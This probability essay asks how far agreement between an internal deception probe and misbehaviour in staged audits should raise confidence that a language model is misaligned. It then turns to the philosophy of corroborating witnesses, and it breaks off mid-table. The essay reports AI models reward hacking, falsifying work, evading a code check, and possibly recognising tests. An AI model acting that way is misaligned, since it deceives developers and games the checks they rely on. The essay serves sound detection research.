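# When Agreement Between Two Methods Adds Confidence: A Probabilistic Analysis

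## How a second finding changes a probability

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, can look for deception in a model in two broad ways. They can examine the numbers the model computes internally, or they can put it in a staged situation and watch what it does. Suppose a developer tries both on the same model. A detector on the internals signals deception, and the model misbehaves in the staged situation. Compared with having only one of these findings, how much more confident should the developer be that something is wrong?

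When two methods agree on a conclusion, their agreement can make it much more probable, slightly more probable, or no more probable than before. The effect depends on how often each method errs and whether their errors tend to occur together. The same analysis applies when two witnesses name the same culprit or two instruments give the same reading.

The hypothesis under test, H, is that the model knowingly pursues a goal its developer did not intend. H includes "knowingly" because a model can also cause harm by mistake. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about how to investigate alarming incidents, classifies a bad action as misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and as a mistake if it caused harm without realizing it. Here, a model is misaligned if H is true of it and sound otherwise, even if it makes mistakes.

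Some argue that a developer should act on evidence of misalignment only when internal and behavioural evidence agree. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes a milder view. It predicts that an alarm from a model's internals will probably not persuade people to take strong action unless it rests at least partly on behaviour that humans can understand. A finding that persuades nobody may still be good evidence, however. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are strict about what researchers may claim about a model's intent, but they accept that behavioural evidence alone can justify monitoring and further investigation. Whether it is wise to require agreement depends on how much agreement raises the probability of misalignment, which can be calculated.

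### Probes and elicited behaviour

Each layer of a language model turns every word or fragment of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses activations to label an example as, say, honest or deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that probes are the technique researchers most often propose for detecting deception. To build one, researchers collect activations from examples that are already labeled and look for a pattern that separates the two groups. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) used a simple version of this method to find an internal signal of reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's grader by a shortcut without doing the work. The researchers took the difference between the average activations of two sets of simple code examples. That difference is a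 direction, and a new example scores high if its activations lie far along it. Because scores vary by degree, the developer has to choose a threshold above which the probe "fires". Probes have attracted interest because they can catch what a reader of the model's text would miss. Goodfire's probes caught reward hacking that monitors of the model's written reasoning missed, and in *Telling FIBS* (2026) the best probes flagged more steps than text-reading monitors at the same 1% false-alarm rate.

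Elicited behaviour is what a model does in a test scenario built to bring out misconduct. Much of the work of building these scenarios is now automated. Petri, a leading tool for this, uses three language models. An auditor model receives a description of the behaviour to look for, invents a scenario, and writes the user's messages and the simulated tools' replies. The target model acts in the scenario, and a judge model then reads the transcript and grades how far the target showed the behaviour. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test coding agents. In some scenarios, for example, a user presses the agent to support a bad code change or gives it a coding task that it cannot complete honestly. Each auditor had 60 turns to plan and run its audit, and a panel of three judge models scored the result from 1 to 10.

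### Odds, likelihood ratios and conditional independence

The prior is the probability of a hypothesis H before a finding, and the posterior is its probability after taking the finding into account. The usual rule for updating is that someone who learns a finding E should from then on believe H to the degree P(H | E), the conditional probability of H given E. *Bayesian Epistemology* (Hartmann and Sprenger, 2010) presents this rule as one of the pillars of that field.

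The sums are easiest in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 2% is odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. To go back, divide the odds by one plus the odds. In this form Bayes' theorem is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is P(E | H) / P(E | not H), the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives an example from a child abuse case, in which the prosecution shows that a child rocks back and forth and that only 3% of children who have not suffered abuse do so. Whether the rocking is evidence of abuse also depends on how many abused children rock. If that is also 3%, the likelihood ratio is one and the rocking is no evidence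 of abuse.

With two findings, E1 and E2, the exact rule has one more factor:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E1 | H) / P(E1 | not H) × P(E2 | H and E1) / P(E2 | not H and E1)

The last fraction is the awkward one. It requires the developer to know how E2 behaves among cases in which E1 has already occurred, and usually nobody has measured that. Conditional independence removes the difficulty. Two findings are conditionally independent if, once it is settled whether the hypothesis is true, learning one of them does not change the probability of the other. In that case E1 drops out of the last fraction, which becomes the ordinary likelihood ratio of E2, and the developer can multiply:

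posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of E1 × likelihood ratio of E2

Two findings can be conditionally independent and still be correlated overall. A developer who sees the probe fire should expect misbehaviour more than before, because the alarm makes misalignment more probable and misaligned models misbehave more. That link runs through the hypothesis that the model is misaligned, and it is harmless. Conditional independence requires that there be no other link between the probe's result and misbehaviour, either among misaligned models or among sound ones.

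### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. The prior probability that the model is misaligned is 2%. The probe fires in 80% of misaligned models (its detection rate) and 2% of aligned ones (its false-alarm rate), so its likelihood ratio is 40. The behavioural test is positive in 50% of misaligned models and 5% of aligned ones, so its likelihood ratio is 10.

If the developer has run only the probe and it has fired, the odds rise from 1/49 to 40/49, and the posterior is 45%. The 2% false-alarm rate is the probability that the probe fires on a sound model, so it does not imply that a model is 98% likely to be misaligned when the probe fires. Sound models are so much more common that their false alarms slightly outnumber the true ones. If the developer has instead run only the behavioural test and it is positive, the odds are 10/49 and the posterior is 17%. With both findings,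 assuming conditional independence, the odds are 400/49, a little over 8 to 1, and the posterior is 89%. The order of the tests makes no difference.

The misbehaviour multiplies the odds by ten whatever the starting probability, but the gain in percentage points depends on where the probability starts. The same finding adds 15 points to the prior of 2% and 44 points to the 45% that the probe left. Hartmann and Sprenger discuss two measures of evidence, the difference between posterior and prior and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and note that they capture different things. For a developer deciding what to do about a particular model, the posterior is the figure that matters. The likelihood ratio is a better guide to the quality of the test, because it does not depend on how suspicious the developer was beforehand.

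Counting models makes the same arithmetic easier to see and also covers the cases in which the tests disagree. In this example, we run both tests on a hypothetical 100,000 models, of which 2,000 are misaligned and 98,000 are sound.

| Probe | Behavioural test | Misaligned models | Sound models | Probability of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fires | positive | 800 | 98 | 89% |
| fires | negative | 800 | 1,862 | 30% |
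| silent | positive | 200 | 4,802 | 4% |
| silent | negative | 200 | 91,238 | 0.2% |

A negative result also has a likelihood ratio. For the behavioural test it is 0.5 divided by 0.95, about 0.53, so a negative result roughly halves the odds. This is weak reassurance because, by assumption, the test misses half of misaligned models. A negative probe result has a ratio of 0.2 divided by 0.98, about 0.2, and cuts the odds to a fifth. The two kinds of disagreement therefore lead to very different probabilities. If the probe is positive and the behavioural test finds nothing, the probability is still 30%, fifteen times the prior. If the model misbehaves in the test but the probe is negative, the probability is only 4%.

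Even that 4% is double the prior. Hartmann and Sprenger distinguish evidence that makes a claim highly probable from evidence that makes it more probable than it was. Misbehaviour together with a silent probe is evidence of misalignment only in the second, weaker sense. In the bottom row, 200 of the 2,000 misaligned models, or one in ten, pass both tests.

### "Not yet tested" and "tested and negative"

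The example has given two figures, 45% and 30%, for a model that has set off a probe alarm and has no known misbehaviour. Both are right, because 45% applies before the developer runs the behavioural test and 30% applies after the test has found nothing.

Among the 3,560 models in which the probe fires, the behavioural test would be positive in 898, about a quarter. A developer who is at 45% and about to run the test therefore has a one-in-four chance of ending at 89% and a three-in-four chance of ending at 30%. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 45%, so the developer has no reason to move in either direction until the result is in. A sentence such as "the probe fired, but there is no behavioural evidence of misalignment" is true whether the test was negative or was never run, so it hides the difference between 30% and 45%. Treating a missing test as a negative one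 lowers the estimate without any evidence for doing so.

It is also easy to give too much weight to a clean result from a test that could hardly have found anything. If misaligned and sound models behave alike in a scenario, the likelihood ratio is one for every result, so a clean result should not change the developer's probability that the model is misaligned. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a version of this problem with the model Kimi K2 Thinking, which in 13% of runs found a way around a code check when it should have repaired the errors behind it. The investigators reasoned that a model which knew its developer would disapprove might try to hide what it had done, so they let it choose how widely a review should look. The model did not pick the narrow review more often after cheating. They concluded that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment, but added that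 they could easily be wrong, because the model might have recognised the situation as a test or been confused by it.

### Where the numbers come from

The rates in the example can vary, and for a probe they depend first on the threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, a probe for falsification separated positive from negative cases almost perfectly by one common measure, scoring 0.979 where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It detected 56.8% of the falsifying runs with the threshold set for a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. Taken at face value, these are likelihood ratios of about 28 and 19. Replacing the example's invented ratio of 40 with them gives a posterior after both findings of 85% and 79%, which is a modest loss. The loss is larger when the probe does not flag a run. At the stricter threshold, that result has a likelihood ratio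 of about 0.8, so it is only weak evidence against falsification. Even these ratios may overstate the probe's performance, because the benchmark counts false alarms per turn and detections per run, and a long run has many turns in which a false alarm can occur.

The result of a behavioural test depends just as much on how the test is set up. Slater and colleagues found that giving the auditor model a real codebase to draw on lowered one target's average reward-hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3. In another pairing of auditor and target, giving the auditor transcripts of the target's performance on a related benchmark raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1. Supplying only the benchmark's abstract, with no transcripts, reproduced much of that rise. The target models were the same throughout. A claim such as "positive in 50% of misaligned models" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the auditor,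 instructions and judge.

These rates are also hard to measure, because measuring a detection rate requires misaligned models and measuring a false-alarm rate requires models that are certainly sound. Researchers partly make up for the lack of misaligned models by using model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, but a rate measured on a model organism may not hold for a model that acquired its flaw another way.

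The prior is even less certain. For court cases, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends trying a range of priors to see whether the conclusion holds. In this example, the two positive findings together raise a 10% prior to 98%, but a 0.1% prior to only 29%. So two people can accept every rate in the example and see the same two alarms, yet one will be nearly certain something is wrong while the other thinks the model is probably fine. Low priors are common in this field and not unreasonable, because alarming behaviour has often turned out to have a harmless cause.

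### What the 89% takes for granted

All the figures for two findings rest on multiplying, which has led to serious errors in court. In 1964 Los Angeles police arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins for a robbery because they fitted an unusual description. At the trial a mathematician multiplied the assumed frequencies of features such as a man's beard, a man's mustache, a woman's blonde hair and a woman's ponytail, and got a 1 in 12 million chance that a random couple would have them all. The jury convicted, but the Supreme Court of California reversed the verdict in 1968, partly because men with beards often have mustaches too. In the British case of Sally Clark, two of whose sons died in infancy, the paediatrician Roy Meadow squared the chance of one cot death, 1 in 8,543, to get 1 in 73 million for two. But a gene or something in the home that makes one such death more likely may also make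 a second more likely. An appeal court overturned her conviction too. Both calculations got the probability of the evidence given innocence wrong, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

For the probe and the behavioural test, the corresponding figure is the 98 sound models in the top row of the table. This number is small because only 5% of the 1,960 sound models that set off the probe also misbehave, the same rate as among sound models in general. The rate will be higher if whatever sets off the probe by mistake also tends to produce misbehaviour. If the rate were 50%, there would be 980 such models, and the posterior after both findings would be 45%, the same as after the probe alone.

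A single innocent cause, such as role-play, could account for both alarms. Gupta and colleagues found that deception probes often fired on text in which nobody was trying to deceive, such as sarcasm, the rehearsal of a scripted lie, and characters who could not know better. Role-play can also lead a sound model to misbehave in a staged scenario. The way researchers build probes may tie the two methods together as well. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) trained its detector on labels taken from the agent's observable behaviour, so the detector's signal predicts behaviour and is not direct evidence of intent. The *AgentDecept* probe was tied even more closely to behaviour, because its activations came from one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed recorded runs of another, Google's Gemini. A probe of that kind has no access to the internals of the model under suspicion.

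The 89% holds only if the findings are conditionally independent, which has to be checked case by case. The simplest case is two people who say they saw the same thief.

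## Two witnesses who name the same culprit

Someone has robbed a bank, and two strangers tell the police, in separate interviews, that Smith did it. One was far away and the other had been drinking, so neither is a good witness. Most people would still take their agreement seriously, because two mistaken witnesses would probably have named different men.

The philosopher C. I. Lewis made this argument in 1946 as part of a defence of memory, which is fallible in the way that witnesses are. He imagined unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. A single report may do little to confirm the story, which may be improbable to begin with, but Lewis wrote that "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*). He compared such agreement to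 repeatedly drawing one marble from a very large number and getting the only white one every time. L. Jonathan Cohen took up the more general question of when one testimony strengthens another in *How Can One Testimony Corroborate Another?* (1976) and again in a 1977 book.

### When a second report corroborates the first

Let H now be the claim that Smith robbed the bank, E1 the first witness's report that Smith did it, and E2 the second witness's report of the same thing. Under the exact rule for two findings, the second report multiplies whatever odds the first one left by

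P(E2 | H and E1) / P(E2 | not H and E1)

The second report therefore corroborates the first exactly when this fraction is above one. This means that, given that the first witness has named Smith, the second is more likely to name Smith if Smith is guilty than if Smith is innocent. The same condition applies to any two findings, whatever the connection between them.

The condition is easy to satisfy under conditional independence, because the fraction is then just the second report's own likelihood ratio. So if the second report would count against Smith by itself, it also counts against him when added to the first. It is also enough to assume, more weakly, that the first report does not make the second less probable if Smith is guilty or more probable if he is innocent. If the first report makes the second more probable if he is guilty, or less probable if he is innocent, the fraction is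 even larger.

Without some condition of this kind, two reports that are each evidence of Smith's guilt can together be evidence of his innocence. Suppose that if Smith is guilty, each witness has a 50% chance of naming him, independently of the other. If he is innocent, there is a 30% chance that an enemy has bribed both witnesses to name him, and otherwise neither does. One report is then evidence against Smith, with a likelihood ratio of 5 to 3. But once one witness has named him, the other is certain to do so if he is innocent and has only a 50% chance of doing so if he is guilty. The second report therefore halves the odds of guilt. From a prior of 10%, the first report raises the probability of guilt to 16% and the second lowers it to 8.5%.

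Philosophers call such failures the corroboration paradox. John Pollock argued that they are so improbable that people may assume, until they learn otherwise, that two pieces of evidence for the same claim corroborate each other. Cohen looked for extra conditions that would guarantee corroboration and claimed that those he found accounted for most cases of it. *The corroboration paradox* (Wagner 2013) examined both claims, partly by simulation, and concluded that neither holds up.

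In practice, the case where the suspect is innocent needs the most care. McGrew, in *Finessing Independent Attestation*, criticises biblical scholars for counting sources as independent too readily, and uses a bank robbery to explain what independence has to mean. If the suspect is innocent, one witness's description should not help predict the other's. Even if neither witness copied from the other, both may have got their description from the same third person, in which case their agreement is only as reliable as that person's word. Independence can also fail partially. A witness who was at the bank may overhear the other mention a mole on the robber's face, and then honestly "remember" one.

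Partial dependence weakens corroboration without necessarily destroying it. Let c be the probability that the second witness simply repeats the first, and suppose that otherwise the second witness reports independently. The fraction becomes

[c + (1 − c) × P(E2 | H)] / [c + (1 − c) × P(E2 | not H)]

If the second witness's report is relevant by itself, this is above one for every c below one. Given that relevance, conditional independence is therefore sufficient for corroboration but not necessary. How much corroboration remains depends on how rarely an independent witness would have named Smith if Smith were innocent, and a simple model lets us calculate the amount.

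### A model of witnesses who guess

*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* discusses a crime with ten suspects, each with a 10% probability of being the criminal. Generalise this to n equally likely suspects. Each witness knows who did it with probability r, and in that case names the right person. Otherwise the witness picks one of the n suspects at random, and may be right by luck. The chance that a witness names Smith is then

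- r + (1 − r)/n if Smith did it
- (1 − r)/n if someone else did it

In the second case only a guess can produce Smith's name, since a witness who knew would name the real robber. The likelihood ratio of one report is therefore 1 + rn/(1 − r), and the prior odds are 1 to n − 1. If the two witnesses' knowledge and guesses are independent, the odds after both have named Smith are

[1 + rn/(1 − r)]² / (n − 1)

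The witnesses in the table are very poor, with r = 0.1. The last column also includes a 10% chance that the second witness just repeats the first.

| Suspects | Before any report | After one report | After two independent reports | After two reports, with a 10% chance of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 55% | 60% | 59% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 33% | 26% |
| 100 | 1% | 11% | 60% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 93% | 18% |

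With ten suspects, two agreeing reports make Smith's guilt 33% probable. With a hundred, the same two reports make it 60% probable, although Smith was much less likely to be guilty at the outset. Going from ten suspects to a hundred divides the prior odds by 11. It also makes a guessing witness ten times less likely to name Smith, which raises the likelihood ratio of one report from 2.1 to 12.1. With a single report, this doesn't make up for the lower prior, and the probability of guilt falls from 19% to 11%. But two independent reports multiply the odds by the ratio twice, by 147 instead of 4.5. That increase of about 33 times outweighs the 11-fold drop in the prior odds. Bovens and Hartmann call this kind of reasoning "too odd not to be true", and in *Testimony* (2003) they discuss how a less plausible report from several independent witnesses can earn more confidence than a more plausible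 one.

In this model, the probability that the named suspect is guilty after two matching reports falls as the number of suspects grows from two to eleven, then rises. It is about 60% with either two suspects or a hundred. In general, the probability is lowest with 1/r + 1 suspects, so the less reliable the witnesses are, the longer the list must be before adding suspects raises the probability.

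A 10% chance of copying removes the advantage of a longer list. In the last column, the probability of guilt falls from 26% with ten suspects to 18% with a hundred. McGrew gives the reason. The less likely an independent witness is to name the same innocent person by chance, the more a small chance of copying weakens the evidence. With a hundred suspects, an independent second witness would name an innocent Smith 0.9% of the time. Once the first witness has named him, a 10% chance of copying raises that to 10.8%, about twelve times as much. It raises the chance that the second witness names a guilty Smith only from 10.9% to 19.8%. Police with two witnesses and a long list of suspects therefore have good reason to check first whether the witnesses spoke to each other, and then how good their eyesight is.

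The model also assumes that a guess is equally likely to fall on anybody. Lewis made the same assumption, writing that a false witness's story is one out of a very large number of "equally possible choices". Olsson and Shogenji (2004), in *Can we trust our memories?*, found that the kind of strong link Lewis needed between agreement and probability depends on the Principle of Indifference, which tells people to give possibilities equal probability when they have no reason to favour one. Real guesses are rarely spread so evenly. Suppose Smith has an undeserved reputation as a thief, and witnesses who are guessing pick him 30% of the time. With a hundred suspects, two independent reports naming him then raise the probability of his guilt from 1% to only about 2%. Police can allow for this when they assess each report, but only if they know about his reputation. Otherwise they will see two strangers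 pick the same name out of a hundred and miss the shared cause of error.

### Cohen and his critics

The low prior, an advantage in the table, is central to a dispute about Cohen's account. The philosopher Erik Olsson took Cohen to be claiming that when witnesses agree, the less probable their claim was beforehand, the more probable it becomes. Olsson objected that this is not true in general, and that the reverse holds in the most straightforward case. For example, suppose that, whatever the prior, each witness names Smith 80% of the time when Smith is guilty and 20% of the time when Smith is innocent. Two independent reports then multiply the odds of guilt by 16, which raises a prior of 10% to 64% but a prior of 1% to only 14%. Olsson did allow that something like Cohen's thesis is true in special circumstances, when the agreement is surprising.

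The guessing model shows how both sides could be right. In it, the error rate falls with the prior, because a lower prior comes with a longer list of suspects, which makes a false accusation of Smith rarer. This depends on why the prior is low. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) describes two independent witnesses who say that a dog died of witchcraft, and two equally reliable ones, one of whom says cancer and the other pneumonia. The witchcraft witnesses agree completely, yet their story remains less probable than that the dog died of the two diseases combined. Witchcraft has a low prior because it is implausible in itself, not because it is one of thousands of similar explanations, and two superstitious witnesses might easily name it separately.

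Bovens, Fitelson, Hartmann and Snyder defended Cohen. They doubted that he meant anything like the claims Olsson attributed to him, and noted that he was writing about independent witnesses, while the witnesses in Olsson's model are not independent in the standard sense. They saw considerable truth in the idea that an improbable story gains credibility from agreement, both for Cohen's kind of witness and for Olsson's, and they extended the analysis to any number of independent witnesses. Olsson replied that they had improved the model significantly but had not successfully defended Cohen.

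Two witnesses who have never met can still fail to be independent in the standard sense. Suppose the 10% chance that each witness knows the robber is the chance that a street lamp was lit. If it was lit, both saw the robber's face, and if it wasn't, both are guessing independently. One report is as strong as before, but two matching reports are stronger evidence than they would be from separate witnesses. With ten suspects, the probability of guilt is 57%, compared with 33% for separate witnesses, and with a hundred suspects it is 92%. When one witness names Smith, it becomes a little more probable that the lamp was lit, and so that the other witness knows too. Unlike copying, this link barely affects an innocent Smith, whom the second witness would still name only one time in n. It mostly raises the chance that the witnesses agree when they are right. A link between two witnesses can therefore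 strengthen a case or ruin it, and asking only whether they are "independent" won't show which.

Cohen's critic and defenders also argued about a second claim, that agreement corroborates a story more strongly the less probable the story was at the start. Bovens and colleagues objected that Olsson's argument against this claim works only for a particular measure of corroboration. For example, two reports that together multiply the odds by four raise a prior of 50% to 80%, a prior of 10% to 31%, and a prior of 1% to 4%. Corroboration is weaker at the lower priors if it is measured by the gain in percentage points (30, 21 and 3), but stronger if it is measured by the ratio of the new probability to the prior (1.6, 3.1 and 3.9). If it is measured by the likelihood ratio, it is four in every case.

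### Reports that are worthless singly

Lewis held that no amount of agreement between reports will produce credibility unless each report has some of its own. Olsson and Shogenji call this Lewis's negative thesis. A report has no credibility in this sense if it leaves the probability of guilt unchanged, which means that the report is equally probable whether Smith is guilty or innocent.

Laurence BonJour, another American philosopher, disagreed. In 1985 he argued that the witness example shows that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". He thought that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation. The argument matters for his coherentism, the view that a person's beliefs are justified because they fit together and that none of them needs to be credible by itself at the start.

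If independence means conditional independence, Lewis was right. Each worthless report has a likelihood ratio of one, so the product of the ratios is also one. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, attributes an early version of this proof to Michael Huemer in 1997, and Olsson later extended it to witnesses who report on different facts. If a thousand people, all known for certain to be guessing at random, all said "Smith", Smith would be no more likely to be guilty than before they spoke.

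In real life, anyone who heard a thousand identical answers would stop believing that the people were guessing. BonJour's intuition seems to draw on this reaction, so the negative thesis has to be tested in a model where the witnesses' reliability is uncertain.

There are again ten equally likely suspects, but now each witness is either honest and names the robber, or a liar and names one of the nine innocent people at random. The probability that a witness is honest is 10%. If Smith is guilty, a given witness names him 10% of the time. If he is innocent, a given witness also names him 10% of the time, because 90% of witnesses are liars and a liar picks him one time in nine. A single report naming Smith therefore doesn't change the probability that he is guilty.

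- If each witness's honesty is a separate matter, both name a guilty Smith 1% of the time and an innocent Smith 1% of the time. The probability of guilt stays at 10%.
- If the witnesses belong to the same gang, and are either both honest or both liars who choose their victims separately, both name a guilty Smith 10% of the time and an innocent Smith only 1.1% of the time. The probability of guilt rises from 10% to 50%.

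So uncertainty about reliability alone does not overturn Lewis's thesis, which holds as long as one witness's honesty is independent of the other's. If their honesty is linked, agreement is evidence that both are honest, because two liars would usually have named different people. The reports are then no longer conditionally independent given only Smith's guilt or innocence, so the case is not a counterexample to the proof. It does show that BonJour was partly right, but the added credibility depends on the police already knowing that the witnesses are either both honest or both lying, and that liars in this gang don't coordinate.

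Lewis's own account of independence was too weak to support the thesis. It required only that one report should not make the other more probable if the hypothesis is false, and it set no condition for when the hypothesis is true. Suppose each witness has a 10% chance of naming Smith if he is innocent, independently of the other. If Smith is guilty, he frightens both witnesses into silence 90% of the time, and the other 10% of the time both name him. A single accusation is again worthless, because its probability is 10% either way. But two accusations have a probability of 10% if Smith is guilty and 1% if he is innocent, so together they multiply the odds of his guilt by ten. This example meets Lewis's definition of independence and contradicts Lewis's thesis. Olsson concludes that independence has to hold whether the hypothesis is true or false. McGrew's advice to concentrate on the innocent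 case is still sound for detectives, because the danger usually lies there, but that case determines only the bottom of the fraction in the general condition. The top depends on the guilty case, which has to be checked as well.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Huemer came to regard the 1997 refutation of BonJour as mistaken and in 2011 proposed two replacement conditions. Independence would mean that, given the first report, the second is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. A report would lack credibility of its own if hearing it, and learning that the other witness did not agree, left the probability of the claim unchanged. Huemer showed that both conditions can hold in cases where agreement raises the probability. But the new definition of independence is word for word the general condition for corroboration, so it assumes much of what BonJour needed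 to show. Together, the two conditions also imply Lewis's position that the first report raises the probability before anyone has heard from the second witness. Under these conditions, the probability stays the same if the second witness does not agree and rises if the second witness agrees, so on average the first report raises it.

Poston uses Paul Thagard's ECHO model instead of probabilities. ECHO scores competing sets of claims by how many relations of explanation and conflict each set satisfies. For a single report from a witness about whom nothing is known, the explanation that the witness is truthful and the explanation that the witness is misleading tie at two points each. Poston finds that truth-telling scores higher when several reports agree. This fits ordinary judgment well. But the scores are not probabilities, so a court can't use them to work out how confident to be, and they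 don't affect the theorem about probabilities.

*Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy, 2013) offers a more modest way around the impossibility results by showing that they do not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. If both witnesses add that the robber wore a green scarf, their reports may be connected because the robber really wore one, and knowing only that Smith did it does not remove that connection.

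### How people weigh a second witness

When two witnesses are independent and both are informative, a second report that agrees with the first should always raise the probability that the reports are true. Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch (2025), in *Evaluating testimony from multiple witnesses*, tested whether people follow this rule. They recruited 60 people in the United States online and asked them to imagine managing a business from which petty cash had disappeared. The starting probability of theft was 50%. When there was no theft, each employee would still report one 10% of the time. One employee, Chris, reported real thefts 95% of the time, and the others did so 15% of the time, which gives likelihood ratios of 9.5 for Chris and 1.5 for each of the others.

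Every participant worked through two sequences in random order. One began with a report from Chris and the other with a report from Edward, one of the weaker witnesses. In each sequence, two further witnesses, both weak, then said that the cash was stolen. After each new report, participants said whether theft was more likely, less likely or as likely as before, and then set a slider that ran from 0 to 100.

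The right answer was "more likely" at every step. After Alan, a weak witness, backed up Chris, 28 participants gave that answer, 27 said that nothing had changed, and 5 said that theft was now less likely. At the other three steps between 31 and 34 people were right. Only 19 of the 60 were right all four times. The slider estimates showed the same thing:

| Reports so far | Correct probability | Median estimate |
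|---|---|---|
| Chris | 90% | 89.5% |
| Chris and Alan | 93% | 90% |
| Chris, Alan and Brad | 96% | 90% |
| Edward | 60% | 55% |
| Edward and David | 69% | 62% |
| Edward, David and Brad | 77% | 67.5% |

People raised their estimates too little as weak reports supporting Edward accumulated, and additional reports supporting Chris made almost no difference. The gap for Chris is small in percentage points because Chris's report leaves little room for improvement. A participant who said "the same" was therefore wrong about the direction but not far off in the estimate.

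The mistake looked worse in an earlier version of the study, in which Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch (2023) gave 60 participants the same story but asked them to rate the combinations of witnesses without taking the reports one at a time. Participants rated Chris and Alan together significantly lower than Chris alone, and adding a third witness lowered the rating again. Only 18 people raised their estimate at both steps. People would produce this pattern if they averaged the quality of the witnesses, since a weak witness lowers the average even while adding to the evidence. When participants in the 2025 study answered directly what each new report should do to their belief, few said that it should lower it, and the most common mistake became ignoring the report.

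After Edward's report alone, the median estimate was 55%, above the starting point of 50%, so participants as a group counted a lone weak witness as slight evidence of theft. This suggests they had not misread the numbers by assuming that a witness who reports only 15% of real thefts is usually wrong. They went wrong when they had to combine a weak witness with a strong one.

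## Witnesses whose stories fit together without being the same

The witnesses to the bank robbery all made the same statement, whereas a probe and a behavioural test support different claims. A probe alarm suggests that the model knew something it said was false, and a positive test suggests that the model breaks its instructions when it has a reason to. Either claim could be true without the other, but they fit together well because a model that misbehaves deliberately is likely to lie about it.

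Trials depend heavily on this kind of fit. *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning* (Schubert and Olsson, 2013) describes a robbery trial in which one witness puts John at the scene, another says he owns the right type of weapon, and another says he paid a large sum into his bank account soon afterwards. Together, these reports look much more damning than three unrelated ones would. Psychologists have found that jurors tend to build stories from the evidence and prefer coherent ones. Whether jurors are right to do this depends on whether a better fit makes a story more probable.

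When witnesses report different facts, independence means that each report depends only on the fact it is about. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, imagine a murder in which one witness says the killer wore a butler's jacket, another says the weapon was a kitchen knife, and another says the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. If all three saw only the jacket and two of them guessed the rest, their reports fit together because the guesses were based on the jacket. The same worry applies to a probe trained on labels of a model's behaviour. Independent reports can still be correlated because the facts they describe are correlated, as with a probe alarm and misbehaviour.

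### Two measures of fit

Olsson uses a robbery with four witnesses to show why fit is hard to measure. Two of them say Steve did it. A third says it was Steve, Martin or David, and a fourth says it was Steve, John or James. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects. The first two statements can both be true only if Steve did it, and so can the last two, so each pair has a 10% probability of being true together. The first two fit together better, so the probability that both statements are true cannot measure fit.

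Olsson discusses two better candidates. The overlap measure, which Olsson proposed without endorsing it, is the probability that both statements are true divided by the probability that at least one is:

overlap = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

Tomoji Shogenji's measure compares the probability that both are true with what it would be if the statements had nothing to do with each other:

Shogenji's measure = P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)]

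A value of one means the statements are unrelated, and a higher value means they support each other. The last row of the table adds a variation in which two witnesses give the same list of three suspects.

| Statements | Probability that both are true | Overlap | Shogenji's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Steve" and "Steve" | 10% | 1 | 10 |
| "Steve, Martin or David" and "Steve, John or James" | 10% | 0.2 | 1.1 |
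| "Steve, Martin or David" twice | 30% | 1 | 3.3 |

By both measures, the two witnesses who name Steve fit together much better than the two with different lists. The measures differ on the last row. The overlap measure gives any complete agreement a perfect score, while Shogenji's measure gives a higher value to agreement on something specific. Olsson thinks intuition does not settle which is right.

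The overlap measure also ignores how many people agree. If two people watched a die roll and both say it landed on one, their overlap is 1. If a hundred people watched, and 99 say it landed on one while the last says one or two, the overlap drops to 0.5, even though the hundred are far more convincing.

### The probability of the whole story

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, give a formula for the probability that every report in a set is true. They assume that the sources are independent and equally reliable. Let x be the probability that a source makes its report if the claim is false, divided by the probability that it does so if the claim is true. This is the report's likelihood ratio turned upside down. Let a0 be the prior probability that none of the claims is false, a1 the probability that exactly one is false, and so on up to an. Once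 all n reports are in, the probability that they are all true is

a0 / (a0 + a1x + a2x² + … + anxⁿ)

Each false claim in a possible state of affairs makes the reports less probable by a factor of x. When two witnesses make the same statement, a1 is zero, and the formula gives the same answer as multiplying likelihood ratios.

Suppose that x is 1/4. The probability that both statements are true is then 64% for the two witnesses who name Steve and 43% for the two who give different lists. Both pairs of statements had the same prior, and the pair that fits together better ends up more probable. The probability is 87% for the two witnesses who give the same list, although their statements have only a third of the fit on Shogenji's measure that the statements naming Steve have. Their statement is vaguer and so had a higher prior. A fair test of whether fit makes a story more probable should therefore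 compare stories with the same prior.

With three reports, even equal priors are not enough. Suppose a robber is one of 100 equally likely people in a small town, and three witnesses report a limp, a foreign accent and red hair. The table shows how many of these features people have in two such towns, Ashby and Barton.

| | All three | Exactly two | Exactly one | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 10 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
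| Barton | 10 | 10 | 60 | 20 |

In both towns the prior probability that all three reports are true is 10%. The probability after the reports depends on the town and on x:

| x | Ashby | Barton |
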